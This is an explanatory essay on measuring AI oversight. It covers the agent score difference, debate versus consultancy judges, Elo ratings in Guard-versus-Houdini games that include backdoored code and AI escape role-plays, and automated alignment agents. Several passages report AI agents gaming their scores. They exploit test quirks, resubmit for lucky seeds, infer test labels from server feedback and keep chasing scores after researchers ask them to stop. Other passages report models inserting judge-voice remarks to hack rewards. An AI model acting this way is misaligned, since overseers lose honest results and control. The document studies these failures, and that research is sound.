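A judge can be right most of the time without overseeing anything, a weakness in judge accuracy that a better floor or ceiling can't fix. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems from GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been right just as often.

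That would score higher than most of the results in the debate experiments, but it would fail as soon as the model had a reason to lie. Sudhir and colleagues therefore measure how much more an AI earns under a protocol by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood.

### The agent score difference

Suppose that training rewards an AI, the agent, for how strongly the judge believes it. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on the same question. In one run the agent argues for the true answer, and p(true) is the probability that the judge then gives to the true answer. In the other run the agent argues for the false answer, and p(false) is the probability that the judge then gives to the false answer. The agent score difference is

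ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

If the judge believes an honest agent with probability 0.8 and a lying agent with probability 0.6, ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. A positive value means that an agent scores higher by being honest than by lying.

The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. The judge in this example leans towards whichever answer the agent argues for, so it would be right only half the time in the usual consultancy. The agent would still score higher by telling the truth. By contrast, OpenTrust's accuracy is above 90%, but its ASD is log 1 − log 1 = 0, since the judge believes a lie as readily as the truth.

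ASD and judge accuracy measure the same thing only in a simultaneous debate between identical debaters. In such a debate, two copies of one model write their arguments at the same time, so the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy counts as the agent. This makes p(false) equal to 1 − p(true), and ASD equal to the log-odds the judge gives the correct answer, which are positive exactly when the judge favours that answer. If the debaters take turns, the order may favour one of them, so the run where the agent argues for the correct answer can differ from the run where it argues for the wrong one. In consultancy the two runs differ completely, because no one argues for the correct answer in the second.

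Even in simultaneous debate, accuracy and mean ASD can rank judges differently over many questions. A judge who gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on each of ten questions gets all ten right and has a mean ASD of 1.39. A judge who gives it 0.99 on nine questions and 0.001 on the tenth gets one wrong but has a higher mean ASD of 3.4.

A naive judge also has an ASD, which is the log-odds the judge gives to the truth before hearing from anyone. An agent rewarded with this score gets the highest reward by agreeing with what the judge already believes. Sudhir and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, in which a model learns to match given labels, and argue that it makes the naive judge a usable baseline even when the agent has information the judge lacks.

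### An experiment on school mathematics

Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 GSM8K problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong answer for each problem, and GPT-4o-mini was the only judge. The five agent configurations were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Earlier experiments had used hidden texts or larger models to create an advantage, whereas this one gave some agents a calculator.

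Besides debate and consultancy, the experiments included a protocol called Propaganda, in which the judge reads one argument for one answer and can't ask questions. This protocol represents training on human ratings. Debate and consultancy each had four versions, which differed in length and in who spoke first or whether both spoke at once.

| Protocol | ASD | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|
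| Naive judge | 1.235 | −0.238 |
| Propaganda | 1.229 | −0.341 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 | −0.629 to −0.545 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 | −0.158 to −0.142 |

These scores use squared errors rather than logarithms, which become infinite when a judge gives an answer a probability of zero. The formula simplifies to 2 × [p(true) − p(false)]. In consultancy, judges therefore gave the consultant's answer a probability only 0.14 to 0.18 higher when the consultant was honest than when it was lying. The last column measures how close the judge's probabilities came to the truth, assuming that agents tend to argue for the answer that earns them more reward. A perfect judge would score 0 and a judge who always said 50% would score −0.5, but every version of consultancy scored below −0.5.

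Debate came first on both measures, but its lead over the naive judge is small. For these two protocols, ASD converts into the average probability that the judge gave to the true answer, which was 81% for the naive judge and about 85% after simultaneous debate. The published averages imply a standard error for the difference of roughly 3.6 points if the errors are independent, and 2.6 points if they have a correlation of 0.5. A lead of four or five points on 100 questions is therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

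Consultancy's failure is far too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. Consultancy differs from Propaganda in that the judge can ask questions, and Sudhir and colleagues infer that this makes the judge easier to manipulate. But the agents' prompts also differed. The consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. The Propaganda agents received the debaters' prompt, which led them to expect an opponent. Running both protocols with the same prompt would show how much of the drop comes from the questions.

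To guess how protocols will fare with stronger models, the researchers also compared each agent's ASD with its persuasiveness, the average score it could expect from the judge. More persuasive agents had a higher ASD in all four versions of debate. In consultancy, the slope of ASD against persuasiveness ranged from −7.2 to 6.8, with no significant trend. Each line is fitted to only five agent configurations, so it is weak evidence for predictions about superhuman debaters.

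### Agents that lie on instruction

ASD requires an agent that will argue for a falsehood, and Sudhir and colleagues obtained one by telling the model which answer to defend. They call this a key limitation, because the results hold only if today's models imitate a dishonest one reasonably well. There is some reason to doubt that they do. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently for its assigned position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same view in different words.

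A model that lied for its own reasons could also choose when to lie. Suppose that ASD, in the squared-error form, is 1.6 on 90 questions and −0.4 on another ten. The average is 1.4, about what debate achieved, but an agent that maximized its reward would lie on the ten questions with negative ASD. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should look at the worst values as well as the average, because a single undetected piece of vulnerable code could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

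*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on whether reward governs what a model argues. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. When the researchers instructed the model to give wrong final answers, training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as without it. This supports the premise behind ASD that incentives matter more than a model's initial disposition, although an instruction to misbehave may be much easier to train away than a settled goal.

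The same experiment also shows why an ASD measured before training may not last. Without a critic, the model learned to write remarks in the judge's own voice into its solutions, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. By convention, it is also 0 for a judge who accepts everything. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

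The researchers went back to using a floor and a ceiling to score the trained model's accuracy. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic (the floor), 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the rewards came from the answer key (the ceiling), so debate recovered 45% of the gap. That figure understates the benefit to someone without an answer key, who couldn't tell when to stop training. Accuracy without the critic declined after its peak, and debate largely prevented the decline.

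### What a score without a top leaves out

In its logarithmic form, ASD has no upper limit. If one protocol has an ASD of 2 and another has 3, the second gives a stronger incentive to be honest, but neither figure shows how much room for improvement remains. An overseer needs that information to decide whether a protocol is good enough to rely on.

The squared-error form does have a maximum of 2, for a judge who fully believes every honest agent and never believes a lying one. The best version of debate closed about a quarter of the gap between the naive judge and that maximum, (1.423 − 1.235) / (2 − 1.235). But the maximum has the same defect as an accuracy ceiling of 100%, because GPT-4o-mini might fall short of it even with the best possible arguments. Measuring a ceiling would require something like giving the same judge a worked solution, which the experiment did not do.

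The two forms can also rank protocols differently. Suppose that under a second, invented protocol the judge believes an honest agent with probability 0.3 and a lying one with probability 0.15. In logarithms, its ASD is 0.69, higher than the 0.29 of the earlier example with 0.8 and 0.6. In squared errors, its ASD is 0.3, lower than the earlier example's 0.4. The rankings differ because the logarithmic form depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, while the squared-error form depends on their difference. Which form is right depends on how training would convert the judge's belief into reward, so the formula should be chosen as carefully as a ceiling.

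### Ratings for overseers and the models they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, avoid a ceiling in another way. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to keep control, and a Houdini, who tries to get past the Guard. They then give each model two Elo ratings, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two of them gives the chance of winning:

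P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the two players' ratings. With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini wins one game in eleven.

To relate these ratings to general ability, the researchers used scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking built from people's votes between chatbots' replies. They expected skill at a game to be flat for models too weak to play it, to rise in a straight line with general ability, and to level off once models play as well as possible. If g is general ability, the rating in the game is

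- E₁ when g is below a threshold g₁
- E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E₂ when g is above g₂

A simple counting game with a known winning strategy produced this pattern. For the four oversight games, the researchers used a statistical criterion to decide whether the data justified the flat parts.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
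|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden enemy | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change to a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

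The success rates are for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, until the chain covers the 400 points. Every step has to succeed, so the researchers multiplied the steps' chances of success and reported the result for the best number of steps. Using more than one step helps only if the game favours the Guard. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. In an even game, one step of 400 points succeeds 9.1% of the time and two steps of 200 points succeed 5.8% of the time. If Guards have a head start of 400 points, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and three steps 56%.

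Debate appears to be by far the safest protocol in the table almost entirely because its judge chooses between only two options. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites it as having the highest success rate of the four, but Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while random players almost never win the other games. With chance as the floor and certainty as the ceiling, debate's 51.7% success rate is a normalized score of 0.03.

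Backdoor Code also has a hidden floor, because the Guard can win without inspecting anything. The Houdini gets five attempts to write a change that passes the program's tests but produces a wrong output on an input of its choice, and if all five fail, the Guard wins. A Guard who approved every program would therefore still win some games, especially against weak Houdinis. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, while the working ones were no harder to detect. Measuring the Guard's oversight separately from the Houdini's failures would require subtracting the wins that came from failed attempts.

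The 400-point gap used for the headline success rates is another choice of reference point. The models in the experiment had Arena scores between 1103 and 1377, a range of 274 points, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points stronger. The rates come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data, which assumes that neither side's performance levels off.

They also depend on the scale for general ability. If another ranking spread the same models over twice as many points, each point would represent half as much skill. In the even game above, the success rate of a single step across "400 points" would rise from 9% to 24% without any change in the models. Arena scores reflect what people like in a chatbot, which may have little to do with catching sabotage. People also have no Arena score, so one can't look up the gap between a human overseer and a future system and calculate the risk from it.

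Engels and colleagues hope that such estimates will measure the chance of losing control of a powerful AI once the games are more realistic. For now, the slopes are more useful than the percentages. A protocol has a better chance of keeping up with progress if Guards gain more from general ability than Houdinis do. That comparison doesn't depend on how the scale is stretched or what size of gap is chosen.

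### Debate as a source of reward labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, comes closer to how developers would use debate in training, where the weak judge's verdict on a strong model's solution would become that model's reward. The judge made its decision under four conditions:

- **Solution only:** the judge sees the problem and the solution.
- **Consultancy:** the solver also defends its solution.
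- **Critic's opening:** a critic states whether it agrees with the solution and why, with no further discussion.
- **Debate:** solver and critic then argue over two rounds.

The solver presents the answer it judged correct and the critic is free to agree, so neither is instructed to lie. The researchers compared verdicts on the same 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The macro-F1 scores here are on a scale from 0 to 100.

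Debate led consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models. This lead has no ceiling to distort it, but it still has a floor. The researchers tested how much the floor matters on the programming problems. They kept every solution and argument from Qwen3.5-122B and changed only the judge, using either the 35B or the 122B model, with either the original prompt or a simpler one.

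| Judge and prompt | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

With the simpler prompt, the result after debate barely changed, but debate's lead shrank to about a seventh of its original size and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). The original prompt had urged the judge to distrust the solver and look for its own counterexamples, which led the smaller judge to reject correct programs. The 14.0 lead was therefore partly due to the judge's poor instructions. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, however, the simpler prompt lowered scores in all four conditions, partly because more verdicts were unreadable.

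The researchers found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. Neither condition held in the two pairs without a gain. An AI reviewer of the transcripts found that gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The critic's presence pushed this judge towards OpenTrust. Because there were only five pairs, the researchers treat the explanation as a hypothesis.

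Like accuracy, macro-F1 depends on the answer key. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges who saw a debate endorsed 90% of the solutions labeled wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only a solution. The researchers traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. Their automated review flagged at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, including a test that required three files with the same name in one folder. Both debaters had solved that task sensibly, but the judge was counted as fooled for believing them.

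### One protocol under three measures

The study reports how often each judge accepted right and wrong solutions, which is enough to calculate all three measures for a single protocol. The next table gives them for the 35B judge with the original prompt. Of the solutions it judged, 73.7% were correct. The first column shows a judge who accepts everything. ASD is calculated with the judge's acceptance rate in place of its probability. The Elo lead is the judge's share of correct verdicts converted into a rating advantage over the solver.

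| Measure | Accept everything | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted (%) | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Wrong solutions accepted (%) | 100 | 61 | 33 |
| Accuracy (%) | 73.7 | 80.5 | 87.9 |
| Macro-F1 | 42 | 70 | 83 |
| ASD (logarithms) | 0 | 0.45 | 1.06 |
| Elo lead, all solutions | 179 | 246 | 344 |
| Elo lead, wrong solutions only | −∞ | −77 | 122 |

Every measure ranks debate above consultancy, but the measures differ on the judge who accepts everything. This judge looks respectable on accuracy and on an Elo rating that counts each correct verdict as a win. Its ASD is zero, however, and its macro-F1 is 42, below the 47 that a coin would get. An Elo rating based only on wrong solutions, which are the closest thing here to an attempt to get past a Guard, puts it infinitely far behind. But because that rating ignores correct solutions, it would put a judge who rejected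 everything infinitely far ahead.

The ASD figures are approximate. Sudhir and colleagues define ASD by comparing a true and a false answer to the same question, but here the wrong solutions come mostly from harder problems. Some of the difference in acceptance rates may therefore reflect problem difficulty rather than the quality of the oversight.

One clear advantage of ASD in this comparison is that it doesn't depend on how often the solver is right. If only 30% of the solutions were correct and the acceptance rates stayed the same, accuracy would fall to 30% for the judge who accepts everything, 56% for consultancy and 75% for debate, while all three ASD values would be unchanged. In real training the acceptance rates would soon change, because this judge still accepts a third of the wrong solutions after a debate, and each acceptance rewards the solver for whatever made the mistake convincing.

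## AI research agents that optimize the score

In the experiments so far, people devised the oversight methods and used a score to compare them. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began giving such scores to AI agents as a goal. An agent is a model that works on a long task by itself. These agents write code, train other models and decide what to try next. They can test hundreds of methods in a few days, which makes them equally good at finding strong methods and flaws in the score.

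### From 0.23 to 0.97

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports on nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on weak-to-strong training. The weak supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, had half a billion parameters, and the strong model, Qwen3-4B-Base, had four billion. The strong model had to predict which of two chat replies was better. Its training examples came from the preference datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test combined unseen examples from those datasets with examples from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

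Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, and code for several earlier methods, but no correct labels. It sent its predictions for the test questions to a server, which returned a PGR calculated from the usual floor (the weak supervisor) and ceiling (the strong model trained on correct labels).

Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers: training the student on all the weak labels, training it only on the confident ones, using an elicitation method that needs no supervisor, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one judge. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

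Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes a score of 1 as the best performance the strong model could possibly deliver. This is an overstatement, because the ceiling comes from one way of training on correct labels. For RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, the ceiling is also a source ceiling, because the labels came from the HelpSteer datasets.

Neither the announcement nor the technical report gives the accuracies used to calculate the two scores. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling model 80%, the agents raised the student's accuracy from 64.6% to 79.4%. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling model 65%, they raised the student's accuracy from 61.2% to 64.9%. The researchers call the gap substantial, which fits the first case better.

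### How the set-up affects the comparison

The researchers chose this pair of models partly because the gap between them is large. They also wanted a supervisor that did better than chance and models small enough to fine-tune in under two hours. The choice makes the scores of both the agents and the human baseline less noisy, and it doesn't favour the agents, because both used the same pair. It does favour methods that give more weight to the strong model than to its supervisor, and these may do less well when the two models are close in ability. The models' small size also affected which ideas worked. Approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed, and the researchers think they might work with more capable models.

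The server accepted unlimited submissions. As the researchers acknowledge, this turned the test set into a validation set, a set used to choose between methods. The winner's score on such a set tends to be too high, and a smaller gap between floor and ceiling makes the PGR overestimate larger. Suppose an agent submits 100 methods that all have a true PGR of 0.23, and the test has 1,000 questions. If the methods' errors are independent, the best method will score about 0.42 when the gap is 20 points and about 1.0 when it is 5 points. The real effect would be smaller, because methods tested on the same questions share much of their error.

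So luck alone can't explain 0.97 when the gap is large. But the calculation doesn't account for an agent learning from each score and adapting its next method to the particular test questions. The researchers found that only a very strict limit on submissions prevented this, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and exploited the test anyway.

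The human baseline is the weakest part of the comparison. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and started with the humans' code. A fairer test would give researchers 800 hours, the same server and the freedom to invent new methods.

People also contributed to the 0.97 by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability tools or reweighting the data. A second team of nine agents without these starting points soon settled on a few similar ideas, and Anthropic puts its result at almost triple the human baseline, or a little under 0.69. Each team was run only once, but the comparison suggests that a small amount of human direction helped a lot. The result shows that agents can cheaply outdo a week of tuning older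 methods, but not how they compare with people trying to solve the same problem from scratch.

### Where the methods got their information

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, first searches the strong model's activations for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones. It does this without labels, by requiring that the model's preference reverse when the two replies swap places. The weak labels then determine which end of the pattern means "better" and affect how much weight each training example gets. After a first round of training on the weak labels, the method adjusts the student further without any labels, by rewarding predictions that are confident and that reverse correctly.

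The method averages the predictions of 16 trained copies, each given the replies in both orders. Averaging would probably improve a model trained on correct labels too. If the ceiling came from a single copy, part of the 0.93 is a general gain in accuracy. A similar gain led Burns and colleagues to raise their ceiling in reward modeling.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, combines the two models' opinions by Bayes' rule. If y is the better reply and w is the weak label, then

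P(y | w) ∝ P(w | y) · P(y)

P(y) is the untrained strong model's preference, and P(w | y) describes how reliable the weak labels are on examples of that kind. Suppose the weak supervisor prefers reply B and is right 60% of the time, while the strong model gives reply A a probability of 0.7. The combined probability of A is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.18) = 0.61, so the method overrules the weak label. It trains the student on these probabilities, uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the labels' reliability, and repeats both steps.

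Both methods draw heavily on what the strong model already knows. Wen, Qiu and colleagues allowed this because they accepted any way of bringing out the strong model's ability. The weak labels may still have mattered a great deal, because the elicitation method without a supervisor scored no higher than 0.23, even after the researchers had tuned it. One could measure the labels' contribution by rerunning each of the agents' methods with random labels in place of the supervisor's and seeing how far the PGR falls.

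### Mathematics, code and a production model

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to the new tasks of judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems are correct. They allowed changes to the training settings but not to the methods. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relies on the strong model's untrained predictions, which are much less accurate for code.

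They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. Accuracy on held-out data rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Without a floor and a ceiling, the gain can't be compared with the earlier scores. It would be a PGR of 0.25 if the floor and ceiling were 2 points apart, and 0.025 if they were 20 points apart.

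Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats the description. But according to the technical report, the trial used the Bayesian method, which had a PGR of 0.78. Nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

The researchers explain the failure by noting that the untrained model had only slight preferences between replies on the production data. This fits the way the Bayesian method works. In the example above, lowering the strong model's probability for A from 0.7 to 0.52 lowers the combined probability from 0.61 to 0.42, so the method keeps the weak label instead of correcting it. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out the model's real preferences because they only asked it to name A or B immediately, without letting it reason first. More generally,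 they conclude that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the data and models on which the agents found them.

### High scores without weak supervision

Agents also raised their scores in ways that used neither the weak labels nor the student's knowledge. Some exploited regularities in how the researchers built the mathematics and coding tests, or worked out the right answers by other means. Others tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest result, or inferred a few test labels from the scores the server returned. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they blocked one method, the agents found another. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

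The researchers used the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to exploit. They had also included a second test set for each task, with data from a different source or harder problems, to expose methods that only worked on one dataset. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data often scored well on the second set too, probably because both sets shared those patterns. Harder problems don't help if correct and incorrect solutions still differ in the same superficial way.

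A high PGR therefore doesn't show that weak supervision worked. The label-free experiments had already shown that a high PGR can come from the student's own knowledge, and the agent experiments showed that it can also come from quirks of the test. On a real problem, the student's own knowledge helps only if the model already knows the subject, and quirks of the test don't help at all.

Readers can usually assume that a method designed by people is an honest attempt at the problem, but when an agent designs the method, someone has to check this for every high score. The researchers say that they can still understand the agents' methods, and that checking one takes them far less time than inventing it would. They expect the methods to become harder to understand and check if agents continue to optimize results alone.

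### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents a different kind of score. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models (two to seven billion parameters). They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate evaluator. Most runs produced 150 to 220 methods within 48 hours.

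The score on each benchmark was the share of headroom closed, which is the improvement over the untrained model divided by the distance from the untrained model to a perfect score. The agents optimized an average of this share over three to five benchmarks per failure.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96 |
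| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | Answers harmful requests that come in disguise | 67 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect what it writes | 60 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41 |
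| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26 |

These percentages don't rank the failures by difficulty, because the researchers used five models, choosing for each failure the one with the most room to improve. They also excluded any benchmark on which the untrained model scored below 5% or above 90%. These choices, like the choice of models in the April study, give wide and fairly stable gaps, but they leave out models that already behave well and might be harder to improve.

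### What the geometric mean rewards

The average was a geometric mean. With k benchmarks, an untrained score of bᵢ and a trained score of sᵢ on each, and a ceiling of 1, it is

G = [∏ (sᵢ − bᵢ) / (1 − bᵢ)]^(1/k)

If any benchmark fails to improve, G is zero, so an agent can't score well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. For sycophancy, the best method closed 67.7% of the headroom on one of the three benchmarks and 33.3% on another, but its overall score was only 26%, which implies that it closed about 8% on the third. A plain average would have been 36%.

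The geometric mean also makes the choice of ceiling less important to the search. The factors 1 − bᵢ are the same for every method, so replacing the ceiling of 1 with another value multiplies all the scores by the same amount. This leaves their order unchanged, though it does change how impressive the winning percentage looks. With a plain average over several benchmarks, a different ceiling can change which method wins.

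The floor matters more. Suppose a model starts at 50% on three benchmarks, each with 200 questions, and a method adds 20 points on the first two and 3.5 on the third. Its score is 22%. If a second evaluation happens to count seven more answers as right on the third benchmark, the score rises to 28%. The same number of lucky answers would raise the score less on either of the other benchmarks, because they improved more.

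A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. The monitor used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so the count includes only cheating that this model could detect.

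*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes agents doing the same on other tasks. In one run, where another model graded a blog post, the agents made about 150 submissions but barely changed the content. They had decided the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting. The researchers asked them to stop and do real research, but the agents mostly kept trying to raise the score, as their original instructions had told them to.

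In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training, and their first attempts reached the maximum score. Since they couldn't raise the score any further, they built their own harder tests and used them to develop a better method. The same thing happened in a second run. Two runs of one task are little evidence, but they suggest that a score can distract agents from a goal they would otherwise pursue.

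### Limits that the search runs up against

Making a model safer can make it less useful, so Chen and colleagues also tested general ability with 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 tasks from IFEval, which tests how exactly a model follows instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

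With so few questions, a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 points before failing this check. All ten winning methods lowered the IFEval score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each loss is within the margin of error, but if the results were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. The results aren't fully independent, because they share a test and some models, but a real decline is still the best explanation. The researchers say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't establish that ability is unchanged. The version titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* says that the methods "largely" preserve capability, but the abstract of the other version omits that qualification.

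The same thing happened with a check on needless refusals. In two further experiments, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a larger model, GLM-4-32B or Qwen2.5-72B. The easiest way to look safe is to refuse more requests, so the researchers rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than before. On GLM-4-32B, the best accepted method closed 21.6% of the headroom, while the best rejected one closed 48.0%. The winning methods in both experiments barely passed the refusal check. When agents optimize one quantity and a check allows some loss in another, the winning method is likely to use most of that allowance.

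### Tests the agents didn't optimize

For each failure, the researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents. The top method improved on the untrained model in all ten cases. To test larger models, the researchers chose whichever of several leading methods did best on the hidden benchmark and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains on that benchmark persisted, but because the researchers had used it to choose the method, it was no longer an independent test of the chosen methods.

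Their independent test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the worst response from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure, including in the larger models. But the size of the improvement can differ greatly from the benchmark score. In three-turn conversations, the winning method for deception lowered the rating from 7.5 to 5.7, and the one for prompt injection lowered it from 8.7 to 2.1. With 1 as the ceiling, those changes close 28% and 86% of the headroom, whereas the two methods scored 82% and 79% on the benchmarks.

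For these two failures, the researchers also audited methods from lower down the rankings. Almost all of the improvement in the audit came between the worst methods and the middle of the ranking. Beyond that point, the agents may have been improving their benchmark scores in ways that no longer affected behaviour elsewhere. The researchers also suggest that such small models may have reached their limit, or that steady progress looks flat on this scale. Four methods per failure are too few to decide between these explanations.

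Using several benchmarks seems important. When agents optimized a single prompt injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark but −11.9% and 2.0% on the other two. It also closed 69.4% on the hidden benchmark, so anyone who checked only that one would have thought the method worked generally. As with the second test sets in the April study, testing on one unfamiliar dataset was not enough to show that a method was narrow.

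Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgement, determines whether a method works. But in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can't directly measure whether an advanced AI system is aligned, so they must use substitutes and judge how much these reveal. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make systematic mistakes in that judgement, and warn that the errors left after optimization will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The deception result supports their point that judgement is needed, since people must still decide whether 82% or 28% better describes the model even though a benchmark can measure the 82% reliably.

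### The comparison with human ideas

For seven of the failures, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 training methods, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

The scoring rules put the human ideas at a disadvantage. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero. Under a geometric mean, an idea that greatly improves two benchmarks and slightly worsens a third gets zero. An agent that sees this can fix the weakness and try again, but the researchers had one attempt and no scores to learn from. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison between people and agents.

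They also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar. In April, different starting points had helped a great deal, but the August agents all began with a shared survey of earlier research, which may have given them enough to work with. Even when five agents started from five different human ideas about jailbreaks, within about 20 attempts their methods were as alike as those of other teams.

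### A perfect score or a trained model as the ceiling

A ceiling of 100% needs no reference model, so a badly trained reference can't inflate the result, and no method can score above 1. But nobody knows how much of the remaining gap can be closed. The 26% for sycophancy could mean that the agents' methods were poor, or that a two-billion-parameter model can't do much better. Grading mistakes, such as wrong test labels, may keep even ideal behaviour below 100%.

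A trained ceiling would help separate these possibilities. Suppose a model behaves well in 40% of cases before training and 60% after. The method closed a third of the gap to a perfect score. But if the same model reaches only 65% after training on correct examples from the benchmark's own source, the method achieved 80% of the improvement from direct training. The agents couldn't use such examples, but the researchers could train a reference model on them.

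One experiment in the August study comes close to providing both ceilings. As the agent, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agent's best attempt closed 65% of the distance to a perfect audit across ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. The ceilings cancel in a ratio of geometric means, so the agent's model achieved 65/72, or 90%, of the released model's improvement, provided both improved on all ten failures.

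The 0.90 overstates the agent's success for two reasons. The agent chose the best of more than 50 attempts using the same audit that produced the score, and Anthropic's own training had to serve many purposes that this audit doesn't measure. The released model is therefore a low ceiling for these ten failures, and a model that Anthropic had trained only to pass the audit would probably set a higher one. The researchers also haven't tested whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
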